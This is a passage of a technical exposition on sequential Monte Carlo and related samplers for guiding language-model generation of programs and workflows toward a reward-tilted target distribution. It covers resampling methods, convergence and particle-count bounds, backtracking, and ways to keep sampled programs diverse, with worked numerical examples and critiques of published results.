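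The rejection version's advantage is clearest with a single particle. Even when the values are exact, ordinary SMC then returns a draw from the prior, because resampling one particle always gives back the same particle, while the rejection version returns an exact sample from the target. Golowich and colleagues also prove that ordinary SMC with exact values can need a number of particles that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of steps.

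### Resampling only when the weights are uneven

Resampling itself adds noise. If ten particles have equal weights, ten independent draws with replacement miss three or four of them on average, for no benefit. A common remedy is to resample only when the ESS falls below N/2. In the other rounds, each particle's current weight is multiplied by the next ratio. Resampling resets all the weights to a common value.

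The choice of resampling method also matters. Systematic resampling lays the normalised weights end to end on a line of length one and places N evenly spaced pointers along it, using a single random number to position the first. A particle whose expected number of copies is 2.4 then gets either two or three, and if all the weights are equal, every particle survives. Naesseth and colleagues report that this often works slightly better than the alternatives, but that it can fail to converge for some orderings of the particles. Stratified resampling divides the line into N equal segments and places one pointer at random in each.

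Before any resampling, a particle's accumulated weight is $v_t/v_0$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and λ = 1, the estimate $v_t$ is an average of numbers between 1 and e, so the ESS cannot fall below 79% of N, by the bound in the section on finished programs. With a tilt this weak and the usual threshold, a correct sampler that extends prefixes from the prior would therefore never resample. It would return the same result as importance sampling on finished programs, and its rollouts would not affect which programs it built.

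The same bound rules out resampling for any λ below about 1.76. For look-ahead to steer the search, the user needs a stronger tilt, a reward with a wider range, or a higher threshold. Without the denominator, resampling in every round steers the search more strongly, but towards $\tilde q$.

### Revising a prefix

Resampling can copy or drop a prefix but cannot change it. If every surviving particle has a flawed second block, later rounds can only extend prefixes that contain the flaw. Yuan and colleagues give this as a reason for adding a step in which the model edits complete workflows, although adding that step means their guarantee of convergence to q no longer holds.

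Metropolis–Hastings moves can revise prefixes and leave the target unchanged. The sampler takes a prefix s, deletes its last few blocks and writes new ones to get a prefix s′ of the same length. It then replaces s with s′ with probability

$$\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\gamma(s')\,Q(s \mid s')}{\gamma(s)\,Q(s' \mid s)}\right)$$

Here γ is the intermediate target, p·ψ, and Q(s′ | s) is the probability of proposing s′ from s. If the model generates the new blocks with its ordinary probabilities, those probabilities cancel, and the acceptance probability is min(1, ψ(s′)/ψ(s)). The sampler always accepts a prefix with a higher ψ and sometimes accepts one with a lower ψ.

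The sampler must sometimes accept a move to a lower-value prefix to match the target distribution. Suppose it revises the first step in the two-step example. For a particle at B, it proposes A half the time and always accepts, so the particle moves with probability 0.5. For a particle at A, it proposes B half the time and accepts with probability 1.17/2.55 ≈ 0.46, so the particle moves with probability 0.23. The two flows balance when 68.5% of the particles are at A, which is A's share under the target. If the values come from rollouts, each particle must again keep its value estimate until a new prefix replaces its current one.

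Markovic-Voronov and colleagues combine these moves with SMC, but after resampling they revise only low-reward duplicates, where they expect look-ahead to help most. This saves rollouts but upsets the balance between moves in opposite directions. If the sampler in the example revised only the particles at B, half of them would move to A and none would return, so a single move would cut B's share from 31.5% to 15.8%.

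Their two stages also have different target distributions. The SMC stage samples at a lowered temperature and weights by reward without looking ahead, while the revisions use the power distribution with look-ahead. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues describe the first stage as fast exploration and the second as targeted correction. Combining them may well find better programs, but the result is closer to a guided search than to a sample from either target.

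### Weighting and resampling in PPDL

These algorithms are awkward to write by hand when a single step can involve several model calls, tools and branches. The sampler has to stop every particle at the right point, copy its whole state and restart it. The interpreter for PPDL, a language by Mandel and colleagues, does this automatically. A `factor` statement marks each point where a score should count.

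A factor adds a number to the program's running score, which is on a log scale. A factor of −∞ rules out the run. When a language model acts as the judge, the interpreter reads the probabilities of the answers "true" and "false". The factor is the log of the share of their total that goes to "true", so a plan the judge considers 80% likely to be correct gets a weight of 0.8.

The same program can run under different algorithms. Majority voting ignores the scores. Importance sampling runs every particle to the end and weights it by the exponential of its total score. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) pauses the particles at each factor, weights them by the exponential of their scores, and draws N of them with replacement. Each copy of a particle includes its variables, message history and remaining code, so it can continue from the same point. Particles run in parallel between factors, but at each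 factor they must wait for the slowest particle.

After each draw, the interpreter sets the score back to zero, so each factor counts once. A developer who adds look-ahead should use $\log v_t - \log v_{t-1}$ as the factor at step t and $\lambda R - \log v_{T-1}$ as the last factor. Using $\log v_t at every step$ would reproduce the double counting described above. However, a judge's score for a plan belongs in the target permanently if the developer wants the plan's quality to count in its own right.

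SMC can help only if a factor comes early enough for resampling to redirect later work. In the hexagonal-number example from the first section, Mandel and colleagues used importance sampling, so every particle went on to write code regardless of how the judge rated its plan. SMC would have replaced some of the weak plans before the code was written. In their programs for mathematics problems, the only factor comes after the complete solution, so resampling could only add noise. Across six models and two mathematics benchmarks, with five particles, importance sampling scored higher than SMC in 9 of 12 comparisons, mostly by small margins.

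Mandel and colleagues tested a longer process with Rocq, a program that checks formal proofs. The model gpt-oss-120b writes a proof, Rocq lists the errors, and the model tries to repair them. SMC scores each attempt by its number of errors and copies the most promising ones. The alternative runs the particles independently. Both stop at the first valid proof, and both have a budget of one million tokens per problem. The table gives the average number of problems solved, out of 244 exercises that range from school algebra to olympiad questions:

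| Particles | Independent | SMC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.7 | not applicable |
| 5 | 82.7 | 84.7 |
| 10 | 84.3 | 91.3 |
| 20 | 87.0 | 94.3 |
| 40 | 87.7 | 95.0 |

With five particles, the difference is within the variation between runs. With ten or more, SMC solved about seven more problems for the same number of tokens. Adding particles leaves fewer tokens for each one. A single particle could make up to 74 repairs, while 40 particles under SMC had at most 9 rounds.

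Resampling suits this task because the error counts measure partial progress after every attempt without requiring rollouts. The exact target distribution also matters little here, because Rocq accepts or rejects the final proof regardless of its weight. A wrong proof therefore cannot pass because of a misleading error count, although the search may waste tokens.

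## When the weighted samples approach the target

A sampler with a limited number of particles only approximates q. Statisticians proved long ago that, under mild conditions, the error of SMC approaches zero as the number of particles N grows. It is harder to show that the error is small with only ten or a hundred particles, and most such results for language models date from 2025 and 2026.

The right measure of error depends on how the samples are used. To estimate averages, such as the share of programs that start with A, a user needs the whole weighted set to match q. If the user only draws one program from the set, it is enough for that program to follow q over repeated runs. A method that returns a single exact sample therefore works perfectly for drawing one program, but gives a very poor estimate of any average.

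### Conditions for convergence

Rohrbach and Jack (2022), in *Convergence of random-weight sequential Monte Carlo methods*, study samplers that have to estimate their weights. Their motivating problem is a mixture of large and small hard spheres. The exact weight for an arrangement of the large spheres is an intractable integral over the positions of the small ones, but a simulation gives an unbiased estimate. Look-ahead values pose the same difficulty, with rollouts in place of the simulation. Applied to programs, the convergence results need five conditions:

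1. The sampler can produce every prefix that has positive probability under the next intermediate target.
2. Each weight is positive, and its average for a given particle is the correct weight, up to a factor that all particles share.
3. The weights have finite moments, meaning that the average weight, and for some results the average squared weight, is finite.
4. The correct weight is the ratio of the next intermediate target to the distribution of the extended particles.
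5. N grows while the number of steps T stays fixed.

Coverage is automatic when the sampler extends prefixes from the prior, because q gives zero probability to any program the prior cannot produce. A truncated proposal can lose coverage. If the sampler draws each token from only the 50 most probable ones while the target uses the full prior, it can never produce a program that needs a less probable token. Applying the same truncation to the prior restores coverage but changes the target.

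An exponential tilt also guarantees positive weights, since $e^{\lambda R}$ is never zero for a finite reward. If a developer conditions on success instead, the weight is the pass/fail reward itself, so every failure gets a weight of zero. If all the programs fail, the sampler has nothing to resample. With a success rate of 1% and 100 programs, this happens in 37% of runs.

Zeros do more lasting damage when they come from rollouts. In the two-step example, conditioned on success and with one rollout per first step, the rollout passes 90% of the time after A and 10% of the time after B. The sampler drops every prefix whose rollout fails, so all the survivors have a stored estimate of 1, and dividing by it later does not correct the weights. Programs that start with A end up with 98.8% of the weight instead of 90%, and adding particles does not help. Adding a small constant, such as 0.1, to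 every estimate before storing it fixes this. The estimates are then always positive and cancel as they should, although the weights become less even.

A noisy reward biases the weights. A workflow that calls language models can score differently each time it runs, and the average of $e^{\lambda R}$ over repeated runs is larger than the exponential of λ times the average reward. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the excess is a factor of $e^{\lambda^2\sigma^2/2}$. With σ = 0.05, the noise raises the average weight by 0.1% at λ = 1 and by 65% at λ = 20. The sampler then converges to a target that favours erratic workflows over reliable ones with the same average accuracy.

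The match between weight and target is the easiest condition to miss, because a sampler with the wrong positive weights still runs normally and converges, but to a different distribution. As for the last condition, a theorem about growing N and fixed T does not cover using ten particles to sample longer and longer programs.

### What the limit theorems guarantee

After resampling, several particles can descend from the same parent. This makes the particles dependent, so the ordinary law of large numbers does not apply. But the new particles are independent given all the particles from the previous round, and Rohrbach and Jack use this to prove convergence one round at a time.

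The weakest result, Theorem 3.1, is convergence in probability. If a quantity has a finite average under the target, the probability that the sampler's estimate of that average is off by more than any fixed tolerance goes to zero as N grows. This holds for both the weighted particles and the equally weighted particles after resampling.

Theorem 3.2 is a central limit theorem for the error. It requires the squares of the weights, and of the weights times the quantity of interest, to have finite averages, along with a similar condition on earlier rounds. The error multiplied by √N then approaches a normal distribution, so using four times as many particles halves the typical error. Resampling at the end adds the quantity's variance under the target to the variance of that normal distribution, so users who want averages should compute them from the weighted set before that resampling.

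Theorem 3.5 gives almost-sure convergence. This means that if the sampler is run with one particle, then afresh with two, then with three, and so on forever, then with probability one only finitely many runs miss by more than the tolerance. The theorem requires a bounded quantity and a bound on the average of the normalised weight raised to the power 2 + δ, for some δ > 0. The same bound on this average must hold for every prefix that the sampler can reach.

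Almost-sure convergence needs stronger assumptions than convergence in probability. Rohrbach and Jack construct a case in which the quantity of interest has a finite mean but infinite variance. The probability of a large error goes to zero as N grows, but so slowly that the sum of these probabilities over all N is infinite. Because the runs are independent, infinitely many of them have large errors. The distinction matters mainly for proofs, including an earlier proof of the central limit theorem that relied on almost-sure convergence. Rohrbach and Jack know of no application that needs almost-sure convergence.

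If the reward has a fixed range, every moment of the weights is finite at any λ. Rewards without an upper limit, such as log likelihoods, can make some moments infinite. Suppose that λ = 1 and the probability of a reward above r is $e^{-1.5r}$. The average weight is 3, so the target exists and weighted averages converge. But the average squared weight is infinite, so the central limit theorem does not apply. The error shrinks only like $N^{-1/3}$, and halving it takes eight times as many programs. If the probability fell only like $e^{-r}$, the average weight would be infinite and the target would not exist.

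### Why resampling limits the effect of noise

Noise in the weights can only increase the variance in the central limit theorem. That variance contains squared weights, and the average square of a noisy weight is the square of the correct weight plus the variance of the noise.

Without resampling, a particle's final weight is the product of its weights from every round, so the noise compounds. If independent noise doubles the average squared weight in each of five rounds, it multiplies the final variance by 32. With resampling in every round, the variance is a sum of one term per round, and each term contains only that round's noise, so the same noise doubles the variance.

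Resampling has its own cost, however. In an example by Rohrbach and Jack, particles start from a two-dimensional bell curve centred at (0, 0), and the sampler reweights them in equal stages towards one centred at (1, 1). The particles never move, so with exact weights there is nothing to gain from intermediate stages. Their formulas give the following variances for an estimate of the first coordinate, with four stages and different amounts of noise in the logarithm of the total weight:

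| Variance of the noise | Without resampling | Resampling between stages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.8 | 22.9 |
| 1 | 40.2 | 29.3 |
| 4 | 807 | 62 |

Resampling makes the estimate worse by about half when the weights are exact, but reduces the variance by a factor of 13 when they are very noisy. This reduction in variance is separate from the usual benefit of resampling, which is to move computation from weak prefixes to strong ones.

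The theorem for random weights assumes fresh noise in each round. A sampler that stores its look-ahead estimates and later divides by them reuses old noise, so the particle must include the stored estimate. Each particle is then a pair made up of a prefix and its estimate, and its weight is an exact function of the old and new pairs. The convergence theorems apply to these pairs, and therefore to the programs in them.

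### The theorems for BayesFlow

Yuan and colleagues prove two theorems about their workflow generator. Under Theorem 1, the final set of workflows converges in probability to q as N grows if the generator runs without the refiner, the component that edits complete workflows.

Most of the conditions hold. The model extends each prefix from the prior, the average of $e^R$ over rollouts is positive and unbiased, and every weight lies between 1 and e. With one rollout per prefix, noise increases each term of the variance by at most 27%, whereas at λ = 10 it could increase a term about 5,500-fold. The proof uses Rohrbach and Jack's theorem on almost-sure convergence, although convergence in probability would be enough.

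The proof fails because the algorithm never divides by the previous look-ahead value, so its weights don't match the target. Rohrbach and Jack's theorem does apply to the published algorithm, but the limit is $\tilde q$, the distribution that counts a program's early promise repeatedly.

Total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event, measures the resulting error on a scale from 0 to 1. In the two-step example, programs that start with A have probability 0.685 under q and 0.825 under $\tilde q$, and the distance is 0.14 regardless of the number of particles. Dividing each weight by the stored estimate would make the theorem true. The theorem's other part, that tilting does not lower the mean reward, is correct but applies to q, not to the algorithm's output.

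Theorem 2 adds the refiner. It assumes that refinement changes the distribution over complete workflows by at most ε in total variation distance each round, and concludes that the final distribution is within (T − 1)ε of q. The proof relies on the principle that applying the same random rule to two distributions cannot move them further apart. This is true of a rule that treats each prefix separately, such as extending it from the prior, but not of reweighting, which divides every weight by a total that depends on the whole distribution.

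Applying the same weights to two distributions can increase the distance between them, even when there are only two prefixes. Suppose one distribution gives the prefixes probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.8 and 0.2, so the distance is 0.10. After weighting the prefixes by 1 and e and renormalizing, the distributions are (0.768, 0.232) and (0.595, 0.405), and the distance is 0.17.

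A weaker version of the theorem holds if the weights are corrected too. With weights between 1 and e, one round of reweighting multiplies the distance by at most e. For five steps, the bound becomes $(1 + e + e^2 + e^3)\varepsilon$, about 31ε instead of 4ε.

Even a bound of 4ε guarantees little about the main experiments, which use ten sampled prefixes and ten refined workflows in each round. Since all the weights lie between 1 and e, the refined workflows hold at least 27% of the total weight. If the step-by-step sampler would almost never produce these workflows, ε is at least 0.27, and 4ε exceeds 1, the largest possible distance.

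The theorem also describes the final distribution as a mixture of q and a remainder, where q's share is the fraction of workflows with no refined ancestor. If refined and sampled workflows score equally well, that fraction is about 3% after five rounds, and the workflows in it follow $\tilde q$, not q. Yuan and colleagues do not specify how the number of refined workflows changes as N grows. If it stays at ten, the refined share of the pool goes to zero, and the refiner has no effect on the limit.

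### How many particles are enough

Golowich and colleagues bound the error of SMC at a finite N. They measure the total variation distance between q and the distribution of one program drawn from the final set, averaged over runs:

$$\mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{\frac{C}{N}}\left(T + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi_t\,\|\,\hat\pi_t)}\right)$$

Here C is the largest factor by which a single step can increase the exact look-ahead value. The distribution $\pi_t$ is the correct one for prefixes of length t, and $\hat\pi_t$ is the one the sampler targets using approximate values. The chi-squared divergence between them is zero when the approximate values equal the exact ones up to a common factor.

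The divergence depends on typical errors under the target, so a value function can be badly wrong on improbable prefixes without increasing the divergence much. In the two-step example, reversing the values to 1 for A and 3 for B gives a divergence of 1.01 and raises the factor in brackets from 2 to 3. The sampler therefore needs 2.25 times as many particles for the same guarantee.

The proof uses the fact that, in SMC, the product of each round's average weight is an unbiased estimate of Z. Multiplying this estimate by a program's share of the final set gives, on average, exactly Z times the program's probability under q. The share alone is slightly biased because the estimate of Z varies between runs. The distance from q is therefore at most half the average relative error in the estimate of Z.

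For BayesFlow's settings of T = 5 and λ = 1, a corrected sampler with exact values would have C at most e, making the bound $5\sqrt{e/N}$. With ten particles the bound is 2.6, which is uninformative because no distance can exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 6,800 particles.

Plain reweighting of finished programs is adequate at such a weak tilt. When every weight lies between 1 and e, bounding the relative error in Z gives a distance of at most $0.26/\sqrt{N}$. That is below 0.083 with ten programs, and seven are enough for 0.1. Even a single unweighted program drawn from the prior is within 0.245 of q. The SMC bound improves on this only above about 1,130 particles. A correct sampler with the usual ESS threshold would never resample here, so it would match plain reweighting.

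SMC guarantees become useful when the tilt is strong and builds up over many steps. Suppose the model gets each of 20 steps right half the time, and the target puts nearly all its probability on programs that get every step right. About one program in a million qualifies, so plain reweighting needs on the order of a million draws. With exact values, C is 2, and the SMC bound guarantees an error of at most 0.1 with 80,000 particles. For 40 steps, plain reweighting needs about a trillion draws, while the SMC bound gives the same guarantee with 320,000 particles.

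Ordinary SMC cannot avoid some dependence on length, even with exact values. Golowich and colleagues show this with programs made of random bits, in which every 1 doubles the value. Under the target, each bit is 1 with probability 2/3. SMC divides each weight by the total for the round, which is larger when more particles have drawn a 1, so each 1 counts for slightly less than it should. With ten particles, the probability of a 1 is at most 0.652.

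Over 100 bits, the shortfall is about 1.5 ones, small compared with the standard deviation of 4.7. Over 10,000 bits, it is about 150 ones, three times the standard deviation, and the sampler's output hardly overlaps the target. The error in this example is at least of order √T/N. The rejection version of SMC avoids the problem because its bound contains only the divergences and is zero when the values are exact.

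The upper bound on the error of ordinary SMC shrinks like 1/√N and the lower bound like 1/N. Golowich and colleagues leave open which is closer to the true rate. In their experiments, values whose estimated divergence was far larger than N also improved the sampler, even though the theory gives no guarantee in that case.

### Errors that build up over many steps

Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, measure the error in approximate values differently. The exact value of a prefix equals the average value of its one-step extensions, and the Bellman error ε measures how far approximate values depart from this rule. For every prefix, the approximate value and the average approximate value of its one-step extensions must agree to within a factor of 1 + ε.

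Let L be the largest factor by which the approximate value can rise or fall in one step, and let δ be the permitted total variation distance. Zhu and Lu prove that SMC reaches this accuracy if

$$N \ge \frac{L^6\,T\,(1+\varepsilon)^{6(T-1)}}{2\delta}$$

For a fixed ε, the required number of particles grows exponentially with the program length T. If ε is at most of order 1/T, the exponential factor stays below a constant, because $(1 + 1/T)^T$ is always less than e. The number then grows only in proportion to T. A process reward model for 50-step programs must therefore be much more consistent from step to step than one for five-step programs.

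With T = 5, λ = 1 and exact values, L is at most e, and the formula gives about 10,000 particles for an error of 0.1. A Bellman error of 1/T, which is 0.2, raises this to about 800,000, so the constants are too large to guide the choice of N. Unlike the bound from Golowich and colleagues, this one grows like 1/δ rather than 1/δ², which makes it the better of the two when the permitted error is below about 0.067. The table gives the number of particles that each bound shows to be sufficient with exact values:

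| Method and source of the bound | Error of 0.1 | Error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reweighting | 7 | 680 |
| SMC, Golowich and colleagues | 6,800 | 680,000 |
| SMC, Zhu and Lu | 10,000 | 100,000 |

Zhu and Lu also prove a worst-case lower bound on the running time of any method that draws next steps from the model and looks up approximate values. The time needed to get within 1/3 of the target grows at least like $(1+\varepsilon)^{2T/3}$, or at least like $L^{2T/3}$ if only L restricts the values. In the proof, the best programs follow one particular sequence of early steps, and the values contain no information about which sequence it is. The method can then do no better than try sequences until it finds the right one. It cannot guess a program, because it must have visited every prefix of the program it returns.

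With L = e and 30 steps, the second formula gives 485 million, ignoring a constant factor. Such cases cannot arise when λ = 1 and rewards are between 0 and 1, because rejection sampling then needs fewer than three attempts on average, whatever the length. The exponential lower bound applies only when λ, or the range of the reward, grows in proportion to T.

Golowich and colleagues give a different lower bound for samplers that do not look ahead. They call a sampler myopic if it chooses the particles for each step without using scores from later steps. Ordinary SMC with a process reward model is myopic, while a sampler that runs rollouts to the end is not. They consider values that are within a factor of $e^3$, about 20, of the exact ones. No myopic sampler can then guarantee a useful approximation for all long programs with fewer than

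$$\frac{\log T}{4\log\log T}$$

particles. This grows extremely slowly. For a million steps, it is about 1.3. The result shows that no fixed number of particles is enough for every length, but it has no bearing on workflows with five blocks.

### Going back a step

SMC corrects errors by carrying more particles. Another approach lets a single particle backtrack. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, VGB (value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking). It adapts a random walk that Sinclair and Jerrum introduced in 1989 for approximate counting.

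They begin with an example of how small errors accumulate. The model writes strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c* with equal probability, and the target forbids *c*. The approximate values are correct, except that they are 10% too high for prefixes ending in *a*. A single particle that chooses each letter in proportion to p times the value picks *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. In a string of 1,000 letters, it writes *a* 24 times too many on average, which is more than the standard deviation of 16. Zhu and Lu prove that the error of this one-particle method is at most 2Tε, where ε is again the Bellman error, so the guarantee is useful only if ε is well below 1/T.

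VGB treats the prefixes as a tree, with the empty prefix at the root and the finished programs at the leaves. From a prefix u with score v(u), the particle can add a step s, with weight p(s | u)·v(u, s), or delete its last step, with weight v(u). Half the time it stays where it is, so that the walk converges. Otherwise it makes one of these moves with probability proportional to its weight.

Multiplying all the weights at u by the prior probability p(u) shows why this works. The weight for moving from a prefix to its extension c and the weight for moving back are then both p(c)·v(c), so the two flows balance. A finished program has only one neighbour, its own prefix, so over a long run the particle spends time there in proportion to $p(s)\,e^{\lambda R(s)}$. This matches the target whatever the intermediate scores are. As in SMC, the sampler must store and reuse any scores that come from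 rollouts.

The two-step example with the reversed scores, 1 for A and 3 for B, shows the correction. From the empty prefix, the particle goes to B three times out of four. At B, the weight for deletion is 3 and the weights of the two endings add up to 1.17, so the particle goes back 72% of the time. At A, it goes back only 28% of the time. Over a long run, 68.5% of the finished programs it visits start with A, which matches the target distribution.

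Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, if the scores are always within a constant factor of the exact values, the number of moves the walk needs to reach its long-run behaviour grows like T² log(1/δ), up to logarithmic factors. The particle may be at an unfinished prefix when the walk stops, so the algorithm may have to run again. With exact values, the particle spends 1/(2T) of its time at finished programs, which is a tenth for five steps.

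They also analyse scores that are accurate only on average under the target, which is a more realistic assumption for a trained model but gives a weaker guarantee. VGB gives most programs from the target a probability not too far below the correct one, but it may produce other programs too often. The proven bound on the number of moves rises to order T⁵.

VGB's advantage over ordinary SMC is that greater accuracy takes few extra moves, because the number of moves grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, but the moves must happen one after another. Golowich and colleagues get a similar rate from SMC by adding a rejection step at the end of each full run. The sampler keeps its output with a probability proportional to its estimate of Z, and otherwise starts again. This removes most of the bias from dividing by that estimate, and all the particles in a round can still run in parallel.

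Zhu and Lu propose a third correction. Their sampler generates a complete program, choosing each step from a pool of candidates, and then uses a Metropolis–Hastings test to decide whether the new program replaces the current one. The number of complete programs again grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, but the proof requires on the order of T² candidates for each step.

In their experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues stop VGB as soon as it reaches a finished program, which saves time but can bias the result. In the two-step example with reversed scores, the first finished program starts with A 46% of the time. That is better than the 25% from step-by-step sampling but well below 68.5%.

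In one experiment, Rohatgi and colleagues used Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a small language model, to write test cases for a Python function. Both VGB and step-by-step sampling had a trained value function and access to the true reward at the end. The researchers compared 1,000 valid test cases from each method with the target, over 20 repetitions. For the distribution of lengths, VGB had an average error of 69.8 (standard error 8.0), compared with 92.2 (standard error 6.6) for step-by-step sampling. For the types of data in the test cases, the difference between the methods was within the statistical uncertainty. The researchers report that most of VGB's improvements across their experiments required extra computation.

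## Keeping the sampled programs different

A sampler with few particles can be right on average and still return a set of near-identical programs, because resampling copies some prefixes and drops others. Copies share every step written so far and can differ only in later steps. The particles descended from one first-round particle form a lineage. A lineage cannot return once resampling drops its last member, so the number of lineages never rises.

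### Eight particles, five rounds

Suppose eight particles start with different first blocks, a to h, and all prefixes stay equally promising throughout. The weights are equal, so every loss comes from drawing with replacement. The table follows one possible run and gives the average over many runs:

| Resamplings | First blocks of the eight particles | Lineages left | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a b c d e f g h | 8 | 8 |
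| 1 | a a b d d d f h | 5 | 5.3 |
| 2 | a a d d d f f h | 4 | 4.0 |
| 3 | a d d d d f f f | 3 | 3.3 |
| 4 | a d d d d d f f | 3 | 2.8 |
| 5 | d d d d d f f f | 2 | 2.5 |

After about 14 rounds on average, all the particles have the same first block. Using more particles delays this. *Asymptotic genealogies of interacting particle systems* (2018) shows that the expected number of rounds back to the common ancestor of a few particles grows in proportion to N, the total number of particles. For the common ancestor of all N particles, *Path storage in the particle filter* (2013) gives an upper bound proportional to N log N.

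Systematic resampling keeps every lineage when the weights are equal, but not when they are uneven. Suppose one of the eight prefixes has nine times the weight of each of the others. Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keep the Lineages Alive* that a lineage with share $W$ of the total weight survives $N$ independent draws with probability $1-(1-W)^N$. On average, 3.8 of the eight lineages survive independent draws, and 4.5 survive systematic resampling. Both methods raise the ESS from 2.9 to its maximum of 8, so the ESS does not show how many lineages were lost.

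Resampling less often preserves more lineages but makes the weights more uneven. For some statistical models, backward sampling can restore lost variety by attaching the later part of one path to the earlier part of another. *Scalable Bayesian inference for time-discretised Markov jump processes via exchangeable particle Gibbs* (2026) uses it because most of 100 sampled paths shared the same early history. But joining the end of one program to the start of another would rarely give a working program.

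### Variety in the target and in a single run

A set of programs with little variety can also accurately reflect a target distribution that concentrates on one approach. Increasing the variety would then require changing the prompt, model or tilt rather than improving the resampling.

Comparing programs from separate runs can distinguish the two causes. Suppose the target splits evenly between first steps A and B, and the weights are equal. Two programs from separate runs start differently half the time, but two of the eight particles from a single run do so only 26% of the time after five resamplings with independent draws, because they often share an ancestor. Dividing the particles among several independent runs can therefore increase variety, although each smaller run approximates the target less accurately.

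Markovic-Voronov and colleagues use the revision moves described earlier to restore variety lost in resampling. The methods below are meant to reduce that loss.

### Flattening the weights early

Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling*, attribute premature exploitation to overconfident process reward models. For 1,000-token partial solutions to 128 mathematics problems, they compared the reward model's scores with estimates of the chance that the full solution would be correct. The scores were consistently too high. Resampling on such scores can drop a good solution before there is real evidence against it.

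Their remedy applies in the first half of a run, whenever the ESS is at most N/2. It raises every weight to the power 1/τ, where

$$\tau = \frac{N}{\mathrm{ESS}}\left(1-\frac{t}{T}\right)$$

and τ is never less than 1. In the example with one strong prefix, a tenth of the way through the program, τ is about 2.5. The strong prefix then has 2.4 times the weight of each of the others instead of nine times, and systematic resampling keeps 6.9 lineages instead of 4.5.

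Flattening the weights changes the target distribution. The strong prefix should hold 56% of the weight but gets only 26%. A sampler could correct this by giving each copy the weight that flattening removed, but this algorithm does not. The change may do less harm here than in a correct sampler, because the basic filter, like the published BayesFlow algorithm, weights particles by their full score in every round. This counts early scores repeatedly, and flattening reduces that excess.

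Giannone and colleagues tested the method on AIME, an American school mathematics competition with 30 problems a year. The table gives accuracy averaged over budgets of 2 to 32 particles and five runs:

| Model and year | Ordinary filter | With flattening |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 2024 | 9.0% | 11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 2025 | 4.5% | 7.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 2024 | 21.6% | 21.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 2025 | 19.8% | 25.1% |

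They write that the advantage is greatest with few particles. But in all four of these comparisons, the gain was larger when they gave large budgets more influence on the average.

They also found that flattening made solutions differ more in vocabulary and in meaning, as measured by models that turn text into vectors. Part of the difference in vocabulary may come from length, because flattening produced both short and long solutions, and a short text cannot contain all the words of a much longer one.

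### When the model's uncertainty is the only signal

*Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues, 2026) resamples particles without a reward model. It gives more weight to particles whose next-token probabilities had low entropy over their latest 128 tokens. Entropy is low when the model strongly favours one token.

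Entropies can vary widely, so a single particle could take nearly all the weight. The algorithm therefore subtracts the set's mean entropy from each value, divides by the standard deviation, flips the sign and takes the exponential. With eight particles, this limits any one particle to about 75% of the weight. Giannone and colleagues also describe detecting "absorbing configurations", collapsed states that resampling cannot undo, so that the sampler can intervene in time. Their pseudocode includes the normalisation but not this check.

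The normalisation scales up trivial differences in entropy to the same range as large ones. A particle's weight also depends on which other particles are in the set, so the weights do not define a fixed target distribution. Giannone and colleagues call the weights heuristic and do not claim to sample from a true posterior.

On the hardest quarter of the AIME problems, using 16 particles instead of 16 independent samples raised the average accuracy of individual solutions from 17.0% to 22.8% for 2024, from 4.9% to 8.3% for 2025 and from 5.6% to 14.7% for 2026. This is evidence that the solutions were better, but not that they were more varied, because copying a correct solution also raises the average. In a published run of a related method, which also gives the model hints, eight particles ended as three distinct solutions. One wrong solution appeared five times, and the two correct particles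 were copies of each other.

### Keeping unequal weights

Ordinary resampling gives all the new particles equal weight. Chopthin, which Gandy and Lau introduced in 2016, only limits the ratio between the largest and smallest weights to a chosen bound η. Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling*, brought it to language models with η ≈ 5.83, which keeps the ESS near N/2 or above. The algorithm finds a threshold a that leaves N particles in total, then treats each normalised weight w in one of three ways:

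- If w is below a, the particle survives with probability w/a, and its weight rises to a.
- If w is between a and ηa/2, the particle continues unchanged.
- If w is larger, the particle splits into about 2w/(ηa) copies, which share its weight.

On average, each particle's descendants together carry its original weight, so the target does not change. In the example, a is 0.079. Each light prefix survives with probability 0.79, and the strong one splits into two or three copies that together keep its 56% share. The drawback is that the sampler spends more computation continuing prefixes that have little weight.

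Chopthin is correct only if the sampler carries the unequal weights forward. If it reset them to be equal, the strong prefix's share would fall to 31%.

Ahmadi and colleagues compared Chopthin with systematic resampling on three models and five benchmarks, using 32 particles and the power distribution as the target. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one particle is correct. Chopthin raised coverage in 13 of 15 settings and lowered it in one. In a closer study of one model on mathematics problems, Chopthin raised the average number of distinct solutions from 13.0 to 15.2.

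When one solution was drawn by weight, Chopthin was more accurate in seven settings, less accurate in six and equally accurate in two. This is roughly as expected for a method that does not change the target distribution. Voting with each distinct solution counted once improved accuracy more, but the winning solution is not a sample from the target.

### Protecting very light prefixes

Chopthin still usually drops a prefix whose weight is far below the largest. In *Keep the Lineages Alive*, Ahmadi and colleagues add a floor, so that before resampling, every weight below 1/N of the largest rises to that level. They call the combination lineage-preserving SMC. The table compares the methods on the example with one strong prefix:

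| Resampling method | Average lineages left, of 8 | Share of weight on the strong prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | 3.8 | 56% |
| Systematic | 4.5 | 56% |
| Early flattening, then systematic | 6.9 | 26% |
| Chopthin | 6.6 | 56% |
| Chopthin with floor | 6.7 | 53% |

The floor has little effect here because the small weights are only slightly below it. It matters more when the weights are products over many tokens and differ by large factors.

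Ahmadi and colleagues tested it on diffusion language models, which start from a fully masked text and fill in several positions at a time. Their sampler used 16 particles and could resample after each block of 32 tokens, usually with the model's own confidence as the weight. These are the results for LLaDA-1.5 on GSM8K:
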